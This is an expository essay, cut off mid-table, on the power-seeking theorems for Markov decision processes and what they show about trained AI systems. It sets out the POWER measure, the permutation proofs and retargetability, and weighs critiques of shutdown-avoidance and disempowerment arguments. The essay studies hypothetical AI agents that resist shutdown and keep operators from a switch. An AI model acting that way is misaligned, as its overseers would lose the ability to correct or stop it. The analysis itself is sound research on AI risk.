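# Power-seeking theorems as evidence about trained AI systems: four accounts of learning from models

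## What are the power-seeking theorems, and why ask what kind of evidence they are?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about goal-directed agents in simplified environments. They show that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals an agent could have make it worthwhile to keep options open and avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) began the series with agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced perfect choice with a much weaker condition. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied trained agents.

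Some people worry that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek power whatever its goal, and push humanity aside in doing so. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, this is widely agreed to be one of the two most central arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. The theorems matter outside mathematics because a proof that most goals favour keeping power looks like strong support for this argument. The proofs are about models in the philosopher's sense, meaning idealised constructions that people study to learn about something else, and not about any real AI system.

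### Useful means and borrowed drives

The informal idea behind the theorems is older than they are. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, explains it with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) makes the same argument for acquiring resources, resisting changes to one's goal, copying oneself and improving one's algorithms. He had earlier named these tendencies "basic AI drives", but he thinks the logic also applies to committees, companies and bacteria. He allows exceptions for what he calls perverse goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

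The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental aim is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that some instrumental aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His leading example is self-preservation. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still need to exist tomorrow to achieve its goal. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this because it suggests the kind of urge people feel. He points out that filing a tax return serves nearly everything else a person wants, though nobody has a drive to do it.

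Critics suspect that people with this worry are projecting human psychology onto machines. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and no more generates a wish to dominate than horns do. In their account, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a more recent essay from Human Progress, also holds that the thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, and adds that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control.

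The point about evolution doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, because neither assumes a survival instinct, and Bostrom opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines. The remark about conditional goals is a stronger objection. "Fetch the coffee" and "fetch the coffee unless someone switches you off" are different goals, and the chess-robot argument works much less well for the second kind. We therefore need to know how common the troublesome goals are, and which set of goals to count them in. Turner and colleagues set out to treat that question mathematically. They trace the tendency to seek power to symmetries in the environment, without appealing to human-like instincts.

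### States, rewards, policies and training

The theorems are about *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), a standard formal model of an agent making choices over time. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, it would include the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. An *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. For each state and action, the MDP specifies the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives the number for whichever state it is in.

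Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … have a total value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected total under the given reward function. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy, but the definition doesn't include a method for finding it.

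AI developers instead begin with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, and score what it does. To improve the score, they use *gradient descent*, in which a computer works out which direction of slight change to each setting would help, moves every setting a small step that way, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI from which the theorems come, the score depends on reward. The result is a trained system that acts by whatever rule its final settings produce.

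Reward therefore defines success in an MDP, whereas in training it influences the network's settings, and only while training lasts. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward supplies the gradients, and so affects how the network behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward there.

### Six ways to assign three numbers

Turner and Tadepalli introduce the central argument with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. They assume that these are the only three ways the game can end, and that the agent picks the ending with the highest utility, meaning the reward attached to it. They then assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in every possible order.

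| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Two assignments favour dying and four favour surviving. The agent attaches no utility to being alive, but it survives under those four because it can't get either fruit if it dies.

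We could simply count the assignments here, but another argument also works for cases too large to list. An assignment that favours death might give 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry makes the cherry the best ending, and swapping those for death and the apple makes the apple the best. Each death-favouring assignment yields two survival-favouring ones in this way, and no survival-favouring assignment turns up twice, so survival is favoured by at least two to one. The same argument works for any three different numbers. With nine fruits instead of two, death would get the highest number in only one assignment in ten.

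The theorems extend this reasoning to whole environments. They compare each reward function with all its rearranged versions, which make up its *orbit*. "Most reward functions" means at least half of every orbit, excluding ties.

The table, though, only counts assignments. To work out how often agents survive, we also need to know how often each assignment occurs. Suppose a developer uses the first row 90 per cent of the time and each of the other rows 2 per cent of the time. Her agents die in 92 per cent of cases, even though the count is still four to two for survival. A commercial game designer would hardly ever make death the best ending, so his agents would nearly always survive, but because of the rewards he chose, not because of the count. Turner and colleagues note that their "most" weights every rearrangement equally, while in practice some rearrangements may be likelier than others,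 and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The results in the table also depend on the agent acting on its utilities. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" chooser that heads for the ghost whatever its utilities are, so it dies under all six assignments.

Thorstad supports the point about likelihood with an everyday example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values could in principle have been swapped, but it does not follow that they might easily have been, given how people come by their values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would multiply the criminal assignments without making him any more likely to be a criminal. He thinks the same may hold of an AI system that learns its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment. That claim is about training and needs evidence from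 training, but the example shows that counting assignments leaves out how likely the learning process is to produce each one.

### From the model to the trained system

A theorem is certainly true of its model. Given the definitions, no experiment could overturn the two-to-one count. But proof alone cannot settle what we can learn from the theorem about anything outside the model. The angles of a triangle on a flat plane add up to 180 degrees, but those of a triangle on the Earth's surface can add up to 270, if it runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round and back. Surveyors use the plane theorem anyway, and they are right to, because they know, independently of the proof, that a field is small compared with the planet.

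For the power-seeking theorems, the corresponding knowledge is disputed. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They still expect the key conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar disclaimer but go further, suggesting that once training methods are advanced enough, trained agents will tend to seek power over the world. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), objects that the existing theorems assume a rather specific kind of goal and a good deal about the decisions an agent faces, but he thinks the idea behind them is right in an important respect. Thorstad concludes that the theorems fall well short of supporting the catastrophic argument.

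These disagreements are about what a result about an idealised agent can teach us about a real system, not about errors in the proofs. Philosophers of science have studied that question at length in other fields, including economics and biology, and four of their accounts are useful here. On the *credible worlds* account, which Robert Sugden defends in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), a model is an imaginary but believable world, and people reason from it to the real world much as they reason from one observed case to a similar one. On the *isolation* account, a model removes everything except one causal factor, as a laboratory experiment tries to do, and so shows what that factor contributes. On the *minimal models* account, a model explains a pattern found in very different systems by showing that the pattern does not depend on the details that vary between them. In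 *robustness analysis*, researchers change a model's assumptions and check whether the result still holds. The idea is that a result that still holds is less likely to depend on any one false assumption.

### Five claims to test

"AI systems will seek power" can mean several things, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for another. Thorstad makes this complaint about Bostrom's thesis, which moves from what would help with many goals to what agents will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he still would not rob a bank. Five claims need separate treatment:

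- The *possibility claim*: option-keeping can arise in an agent that nobody gave a drive for power.
- The *mechanism claim*: in real training, an action that leads to more outcomes gains favour for that reason.
- The *tendency claim*: across the rewards and data that developers might use, most training runs produce systems that keep their options open.
- The *prediction claim*: a particular trained system will keep its options open or avoid shutdown in a new situation.
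- The *disempowerment claim*: trained systems will pursue power far enough to take control away from humanity.

The Pac-Man table already nearly establishes the possibility claim, at least for an ideal chooser. It also counters the objection that only an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid its own end. It does not establish the mechanism claim, because it involves no training.

Either the mechanism claim or the tendency claim could be true without the other. The number of outcomes an action leaves open might affect what a system learns in training, but stronger influences might usually cancel that effect. There would then be a mechanism but no general tendency. Or most systems might resist shutdown for an unrelated reason, such as having learned from human writing in which characters fight to stay alive. The tendency claim would then be true, but the theorems would not help explain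 why.

Even a strong tendency has exceptions, as the two death-favouring rows show. Using the count to predict what a single agent will do therefore requires grounds for treating that agent as a typical draw from the table, unless we already know its row, in which case we don't need the count.

The disempowerment claim adds the question of how much power an agent seeks. Thorstad observes that most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want control over everyone else. The claim also concerns other people's loss of control, which the formal definition of power does not measure. Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, which someone could use to help humanity or to rule it. They conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why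 seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

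## What do the theorems about optimal policies prove?

The Pac-Man table compares three ways for a game to end. In a full Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state, and it may settle in one or cycle through several. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare options that unfold over time, which they explain with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can turn left into one room, turn right into another, or enter a terminal state, which it can never leave. Each room has a doorway and two further states, labelled here as A and B on the left and C and D on the right.

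| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Left doorway, right doorway or terminal state |
| Left doorway | A or B |
| A | A or B |
| B | A |
| Right doorway | C or D |
| C | C or D |
| D | C or D |
| Terminal state | Terminal state |

Neither room has an exit. The only difference is that the agent can stay indefinitely at either C or D in the right room, but only at A in the left room, because B always leads back to A.

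### Counting options

A *visit distribution* lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that starts at A and stays there makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to A. An agent that starts at A and alternates between A and B makes about 5.3 discounted visits to A and 4.7 to B. We find a policy's value by multiplying the discounted visits to each state by that state's reward and adding the results.

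Visit distributions don't depend on the rewards, so the set available from a state s, written F(s), represents the agent's options there. From the terminal state, the agent has one option, to stay. From A it has two, to stay or to alternate. From C it has three, to stay, to alternate, or to move to D and stay there.

Alternating between C and D can never be the only best choice, because the agent does at least as well by resting at whichever of the two has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call an option like this dominated and can disregard it in their theorems. But alternating between A and B can be the only best choice, because if B has the higher reward, the agent can keep collecting it only by going back and forth.

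### The formula for POWER

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals by treating each reward function as a goal. The highest total reward the agent could get from a state measures how well it could pursue that goal from there, and the average over many reward functions measures how well it could pursue goals in general.

They make two corrections to this average. The agent can't influence the reward of the state it is already in, so they subtract that reward. The total also tends to grow without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, so they rescale it. The result is

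POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected total available from s under the reward function R. The average runs over whatever distribution of reward functions we have chosen.

Suppose we draw the reward of each state independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the terminal state, the agent gets the same reward forever. One draw averages 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. From C, the agent can settle in the better of two states. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so C has a POWER of 2/3.

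The value for A depends on two rewards, a at A and b at B. If a is larger, the agent stays and receives a at every step. If b is larger, it receives b, a, b, a and so on. After rescaling, the return in both cases is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), which averages (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59, between the values for the terminal state and for C, because the agent can reach the better state on the left but may not be able to stay there.

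These figures depend on how we drew the rewards. If the terminal state always had a reward of 1 and every other state 0, the terminal state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a comparison that reflected the structure of the environment rather than one choice of distribution, so they used permutations.

### Why swapping rewards gives a proof

If we swap the names of A and C, and those of B and D, "stay at A" becomes "stay at C", and "alternate between A and B" becomes "alternate between C and D". Both renamed options are available from C, so F(C) *contains a copy of* F(A). The renaming must exchange pairs of states and leave the rest alone, so that doing it twice restores the original names. No such renaming shows that F(A) contains a copy of F(C), because the left room has only one state where the agent can stay.

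Suppose some reward function gives A more POWER than C. For example, let the discount rate be 0.5 and the rewards be 6 at A, 8 at B, 3 at C and 5 at D. With a single reward function there is nothing to average, so A has a POWER of 7.33 and C has 5. If we exchange the rewards of the two rooms, C has a reward of 6, D has 8, A has 3 and B has 5. C then has a POWER of 8 and A has 4.33, so C has more POWER than A.

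This always happens, for a reason that takes two steps to see. After the exchange, the agent at C can copy whatever the agent at A could do before, and earn the same rewards, so C's new score is at least A's old score (8 against 7.33). For the same reason, C's old score was at least A's new one (5 against 4.33). We assumed that A's old score was above C's old score, so

C after ≥ A before > C before ≥ A after.

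Each reward function that favours A therefore has a partner that favours C, and no two share a partner, so in any orbit the versions that favour A can't outnumber those that favour C. The same argument works when we permute a distribution of reward functions instead of a single one.

So C has at least as much POWER as A for "most" reward functions, meaning at least half of those in every orbit, not counting ties. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the state with more options can't lose.

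However, C can also tie with A or lead only narrowly. If one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are eight possible assignments. A has more POWER in two of them, C has more in two, and they tie in four. If two states have a reward of 1, there are 28 assignments. C has more POWER in 11, A has more in 9, and they tie in 8. The majority in the Pac-Man example was larger, at two to one, because two separate swaps each turned every death-favouring assignment into a survival-favouring one, whereas here there is only one swap.

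As in the Pac-Man table, these counts give every permuted version equal weight, however likely it is in practice. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when we know exactly which reward function an agent will optimise. That is true, but the theorem then adds a fact about the permuted versions that the developer didn't choose. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that even a well-meaning designer may find it hard to specify a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That could well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering, which the proof doesn't support.

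### Four results and their conditions

The paper's main results all use this kind of comparison.

| Result | What holds for most reward functions | Main condition | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | One state has at least as much POWER as another | Its options contain a copy of the other state's non-dominated options | Any |
| Proposition 6.9 | One action leads to at least as much POWER as another, and is at least as likely to be optimal | The options after it contain a copy of the options after the other action | Any |
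| Theorem 6.13 | Optimal policies end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares states with the remaining non-dominated patterns | Average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | Optimal policies don't settle in any one given state | The agent can also settle in some other state | Average reward only |

Proposition 6.6 compares states, and the argument about A and C is an instance of it. Proposition 6.9 compares actions, which is closer to what we want to know about behaviour, but each half needs a further condition. For the half about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to its present state after taking the action with fewer options. For the half about optimality, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that lie beyond the two actions. Turning right and turning left at the start meet both conditions,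 so turning right is optimal at least as often as turning left at every discount rate.

Each of the three inequalities in the small environment compares only two states. The terminal state has less POWER than A for most reward functions, and A has less than C for most, but Turner and colleagues point out that these need not be the same reward functions. We can't infer that most reward functions put all three states in that order.

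Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 cover agents that maximise only their average reward over an infinite future. Gains and losses along the way don't affect that average, which depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state. From the start there are six patterns: resting at A, at C, at D or in the terminal state, alternating between A and B, and alternating between C and D. The right-hand room has more useful patterns than the terminal state, so most reward functions favour ending up in the room over the terminal state.

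The theorem is much easier to apply with average reward, which ignores the route to a destination. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require as hard to satisfy, but with average reward only the destinations have to match. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the patterns it could follow in one room have counterparts in the other two, whatever the corridors between them look like.

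### How shutdown comes in

The person building the model introduces shutdown by representing it as a terminal state, one that leads only to itself. The mathematics itself does not refer to shutdown.

Corollary 6.14 then applies, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward won't settle in any particular state if it could settle elsewhere. Suppose again that one of the eight states has a reward of 1. If it is the terminal state, shutting down is best. If it is A, B, C or D, going to one of the rooms is best. If it is the start or a doorway, which the agent leaves for good, every long-run average is zero and all the options tie. Shutting down is therefore best in one case and going to a room is best in four, with ties in the other three.

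An agent can pass through an ordinary state without settling there. A robot might pause in the middle of a room and move on, and the corollary only makes it unlikely to stay on that spot for ever. A terminal state has no way out, so an agent that isn't going to stay there must avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues use this fact to get from a result about settling to a result about avoiding shutdown.

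"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a Pac-Man example that shows how much the result depends on the details of the model. The paper treats each "game over" screen as a terminal state that displays the final positions of the player and the ghosts. Dying now leads to one such screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available, so most reward functions favour not dying now. But those outcomes include dying later somewhere else in the maze, which leads to a different screen. The corollary therefore shows that most reward functions favour avoiding this immediate death, but not that most favour living for ever.

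The restriction to average reward is also easy to overlook. In explaining the paper, Thorstad applies Proposition 6.9, which covers every discount rate, to this environment and concludes that most reward functions favour going left over shutting down however much the agent discounts the future. The proposition doesn't support that conclusion. The agent can reach the terminal state in one step but needs two to reach A, so no renaming of states turns the first path into the second.

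A simple case shows that the conclusion is false. Suppose one state has a reward of −1, all the others have a reward of 0, and the discount rate is anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. If the bad state is the terminal state, going left is better than shutting down. If it is the left doorway or A, shutting down is better, because an agent that goes left can't avoid either of them. In the other five cases, both actions are optimal. Shutting down is therefore better in two cases and going left in only one. With average reward, passing once through a bad doorway doesn't lower the average, so each action is better in one case.

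This error doesn't weaken Thorstad's objections to the paper. If anything, it strengthens them. It does show that the shutdown result is about extremely patient agents. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as the discount rate approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimality to future work.

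### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies need not seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of the best achievable totals. An appendix to the paper proves this with a small example. At one state, an agent can go north or north-east. With uniformly drawn rewards and no discounting, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of only 2/3. But going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, and going north with probability 1/3.

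An example about education has the same structure. Suppose that college leads to two careers and trade school leads to a third, but that trade-school graduates can still go on to college. Trade school keeps all three careers open, so it gives a person more power in the formal sense. But if each career is equally likely to suit her best, there is a two-in-three chance that she does better to go straight to college, because trade school would be a detour.

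Turner and colleagues attribute the gap between POWER and the probability that an action is optimal to the difference between a mean and a median. POWER reflects how much better one option is than another, while the probability depends only on which option is better. The two measures agree at what they call a fork in the road, where each action leads to a separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

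In an early account of the theory, Turner himself drew too strong a conclusion from a theorem, presenting it as showing that agents tend to head for states with more power. The theorem linked the probability that a set of options is optimal to the POWER those options contribute. After two colleagues pointed out a problem, he published a correction explaining that the link was partly circular, because working out the options' contribution requires already knowing how likely they are to be optimal. He knew of no mistake in the proofs, only in his interpretation of them. The 2021 results avoid this circularity by deriving both POWER and optimality from the "copy" condition, which we can check by looking at the environment alone.

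The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. As Turner and colleagues observe, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment in which the right-hand branch leads to three outcomes and the left-hand branch to two. Two of the outcomes on the right each depend on finding a single action among an astronomically large number. The right-hand branch has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it can do more on the left.

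The paper offers a modified definition that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows of, but the main theorems don't use it. They assume that the agent always chooses optimally, an assumption that Turner and Tadepalli later replaced with retargetability.

### Which environments meet the conditions?

The paper's abstract says that many environments have the required symmetries. In online discussions, one critic repeatedly argued that the theorems cover far fewer cases than readers would suppose, and that very few people had understood the conditions well enough to notice. Turner answered that the theorems hold in every finite MDP that meets the conditions stated in the paper. These claims can both be true. The disagreement is about how many interesting environments meet the conditions, and looking at what the conditions rule out helps answer that.

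One difficulty is that, although the definitions allow for random events, a copy must match their probabilities exactly. Suppose the left door opens half the time and the right door 51 per cent of the time, and the rooms behind them are identical. Renaming states can't turn 50 per cent into 51, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other, and the theorems don't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes Theorem 6.13 harder to use. Turner expects environments that almost have the right symmetries to almost obey the theorems. This is plausible, since a tiny change in the probabilities should alter the best action only where the choice was already close, but the paper leaves it for future work.

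Reversible actions cause a different problem. If the agent could walk out of either room, going left would no longer rule out anything on the right, and Proposition 6.9 would not apply. The choice would also matter less, because when an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The comparison is therefore about actions the agent cannot undo, and shutdown is a natural example only if nobody is going to switch the system back on.

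The critic also objected that the theorems may fail where the environment contains cycles. Cycles alone don't rule them out, as the small environment contains two. But a renaming preserves the shape of a cycle, so if the only loop of three states is on the left, the options on the right can't contain a copy of those on the left. The theorems then don't apply, even if the right has a thousand separate terminal states and plainly offers more options.

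A further objection concerns how we divide the world into states. We could add a complete record of the agent's past actions to each state without changing anything that happens. The map of the environment would then branch like a tree, and if the agent had the same number of actions everywhere, every point on the tree would have equally many branches ahead of it. The critic argued that all states would then have the same POWER when we draw their rewards independently from one distribution. A "dead" agent whose useless button presses were still recorded would have as many futures as a living one. Few people would describe Pac-Man this way, but the objection shows that the number of options depends on which differences we treat as differences between states. Thorstad relies on the same dependence when he imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones.

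The choice of states also matters for the rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because doing so reduces its options. The critic replied that a reward function that doesn't depend on the vase gives no reason to spare it. Turner responded that there are fewer ways for breaking the vase to be optimal. He is right about the count, because if we assign a separate number to every full description of the room, almost every assignment will depend on the vase. But the reward functions that people write leave most things out. A developer who rewards a robot for reaching the door gives the same reward whether or not the vase is intact, and if both routes take equally long, her case is a tie, which the theorem leaves out. So the theorem could be correct about the room even if almost every robot that people train there is indifferent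 to the vase.

These objections weaken the step from "many environments have these symmetries" to "the environments we care about have them", though none of them identifies an error in the proofs. For a real system, someone would have to specify the states, show that shutdown is terminal and confirm that the options match. The paper gives examples and reasons for optimism, but it doesn't do this for a realistic environment.

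### POWER and power over people

The eight-state environment contains only one agent. If we added people, they would be part of its surroundings, affecting which state follows each action, and POWER would still measure only the agent's own prospects. Having two places to rest instead of one raises its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, whatever those places represent. The agent might have gained the second by learning Portuguese or by locking its operators out of the control room.

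Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the disempowerment claim is therefore about something the formula leaves out. They suggest that an agent that maximised average reward would generally stop us from deactivating it if it physically could. From this they conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. That may be true where resources are scarce and one agent's gain is another's loss, but false where agents gain more by trading. We can't use the theorems to determine which situation we are in, because the model contains no second agent who could lose or trade anything.

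The paper also cites experiments with games that a person and an artificial player play together, using a measure called *empowerment*, which is roughly how much a player's actions influence what that player will later observe. The artificial player becomes an adversary if it minimises the person's empowerment and a helpful companion if it maximises it. These experiments give us good reason to care how an agent affects other people's options. But their designers wrote the other player's empowerment into the objective, so the experiments don't settle whether an agent would reduce it without being told to, merely by keeping its own options open.

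Thorstad makes a more general complaint, which he calls *premise shifting*. He takes his version of the catastrophic argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its later steps are that some badly designed systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, that this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that to support these steps, we need to show that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some aim to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Turner and colleagues argue instead that agents will resist being switched off. He thinks this belongs at a later stage of the argument. If we already had reason to expect an agent to try to disempower us, the shutdown result would answer the objection that we could just turn it off, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect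 the attempt.

Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. One is to argue that keeping options open requires an agent to take as many resources as possible, partly so that humans can't use them to close those options. Thorstad answers with work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may lean towards preserving options. Gallow points out that disempowering humans might remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Even if disempowering humans would preserve options, an agent might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The other way is to say that an agent that seeks POWER is already seeking power in the worrying sense. But an agent also seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to save the whales or benefit humanity.

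Turner and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Thorstad states the shutdown premise as a claim about agents that are already pursuing catastrophic aims, but the corollary has no such restriction. It counts over all the permuted versions of any reward function, including ones with innocent goals. Suppose an agent's only aim is to catalogue beetles, and its operators want to switch it off because it uses too much electricity. If it does better by continuing, it has a reason to keep them from the switch, and keeping people from a switch they are entitled to use is already a small loss of human control. Thorstad therefore separates the earlier and later stages of the argument too sharply here, since the shutdown result can bear on how conflicts begin as well as on how a hostile agent would defend itself.

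The answer supports the possibility of a conflict over a switch, but falls far short of supporting the disempowerment claim. Corollary 6.14 compares shutdown with all the other long-run outcomes taken together. In some of them the agent has disabled the switch. In others the operators have fitted a more efficient processor, or the agent has persuaded them that the beetles are worth the electricity, or it has worked so well that nobody wants to turn it off. The corollary doesn't rank these outcomes, and Turner and colleagues note that Theorem 6.13, from which it follows, concerns where agents end up, not which actions they take to get there. It also leaves out the risks of a fight. An agent that would gain a little from staying on could lose much more by attacking people who can fight back. Whether it would lose more depends on its abilities and theirs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

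A richer model could address these points, but it would need operators with aims of their own, a switch under their control, several ways for the agent to influence them, and a measure of what they could still achieve afterwards. Someone might then prove that, for most of the agent's reward functions, the operators end up able to do less. Turner and colleagues have not proved this, and no philosophical account of models can make up for the missing proof. The four accounts differ over what justifies applying a model's result to the world, but under all of them there must first be a result to apply. Even if we find the eight-state world entirely believable, think that it isolates a real cause, or discover that its theorems hold under every assumption we try, it contains nobody who could lose control, so the disempowerment claim has to rest on other evidence.

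## What does the extension to retargetable decision-makers add?

Turner and Tadepalli replace the 2021 model's assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, but they do not add the people missing from that model. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if we can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another by rearranging the numbers we feed into it.

In a later comment on Turner and Tadepalli's paper, Turner describes retargetability as the key mechanism behind the 2021 results. He now considers the focus on optimal policies a "red herring" for the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. If he is right, the 2022 theorem is a more promising basis than the 2021 ones for finding a connection with real training.

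### Simple and multiple retargetability

A decision procedure takes a *parameter* θ and produces each outcome with some probability. For an optimal agent, θ is the reward function, but it can be something else. In one of the paper's examples, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if θ is 1 and survives otherwise. This example has no rewards, but swapping 1 with any other number still moves him from death to survival.

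Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death on one side and the two fruits on the other, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in A. Under Definition 3.3, the procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if some permutation φ reverses the result wherever A is ahead:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

The same φ has to work for every such θ. Swapping the numbers assigned to death and the cherry works for the utility-maximising Pac-Man. Proposition 3.4 states that if a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit it favours B over A for at least as many parameters as it favours A over B. The 2021 theorems use "most" in the same sense.

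Definition 3.5 strengthens the condition. A procedure is *multiply retargetable* if, for each orbit, we can find n permutations that meet three requirements whenever they act on parameters that put A ahead:

- Each permutation produces a parameter that puts B ahead.
- Each parameter produced in this way belongs to the set of parameters we are allowing.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

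By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that put B ahead as parameters that put A ahead.

### The counting proof

Suppose k parameters in an orbit put A ahead. Applying the first permutation to them gives k different parameters, because permutations are reversible and so never send two parameters to the same one. By the first two requirements, all k results put B ahead and belong to the allowed set. The second permutation gives another k, and by the third requirement none of these is among the first k. Together, the n permutations give nk different parameters that put B ahead, which proves the theorem. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four assignments that favour survival.

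The third requirement is easy to overlook, but Turner and Tadepalli give a contrived example in which the result fails without it. Let the utilities be 1, 2 and 3, written in the order death, cherry, apple. The procedure favours death under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival under the other three assignments. Swapping death's number with either fruit's number always turns a death-favouring assignment into a survival-favouring one. The count is still three to three, not the two to one we might expect, because the six swaps reach only three assignments, each of them twice.

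The number n is the main mathematical gain over the 2021 paper, which guaranteed only a bare majority. In the eight-state environment, an agent that avoids shutdown can stay at A, C or D. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal, or ties for optimal, for at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

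Thorstad directs his criticisms at the 2021 paper but expects many of them to carry over to its extensions. His objection that some reward functions are far likelier than others carries over in part. We can leave out reward functions that nobody would use, but the requirement about allowed parameters means we then have to check that the permutations stay within the remaining set. If a developer uses only reward functions that rank shutdown highest, swapping shutdown's reward with another outcome's gives a reward function she would never use, so the requirement fails and the theorem does not apply to her. Where the requirement does hold, the theorem still counts every allowed parameter equally.

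### Which procedures qualify?

Theorem 3.6 itself does not require B to be larger than A. The connection with options comes from a further theorem about procedures whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and the permutations that match them leave the full set of options unchanged, such a procedure favours B by at least n to one, because it ignores the options' names. For example, if it chooses death when death is worth 10, it will choose the cherry after we swap the utilities of death and the cherry.

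Many procedures other than maximising meet this condition. The table shows how several of them behave under the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0 to Pac-Man's three endings.

| Procedure | Death likelier | Survival likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
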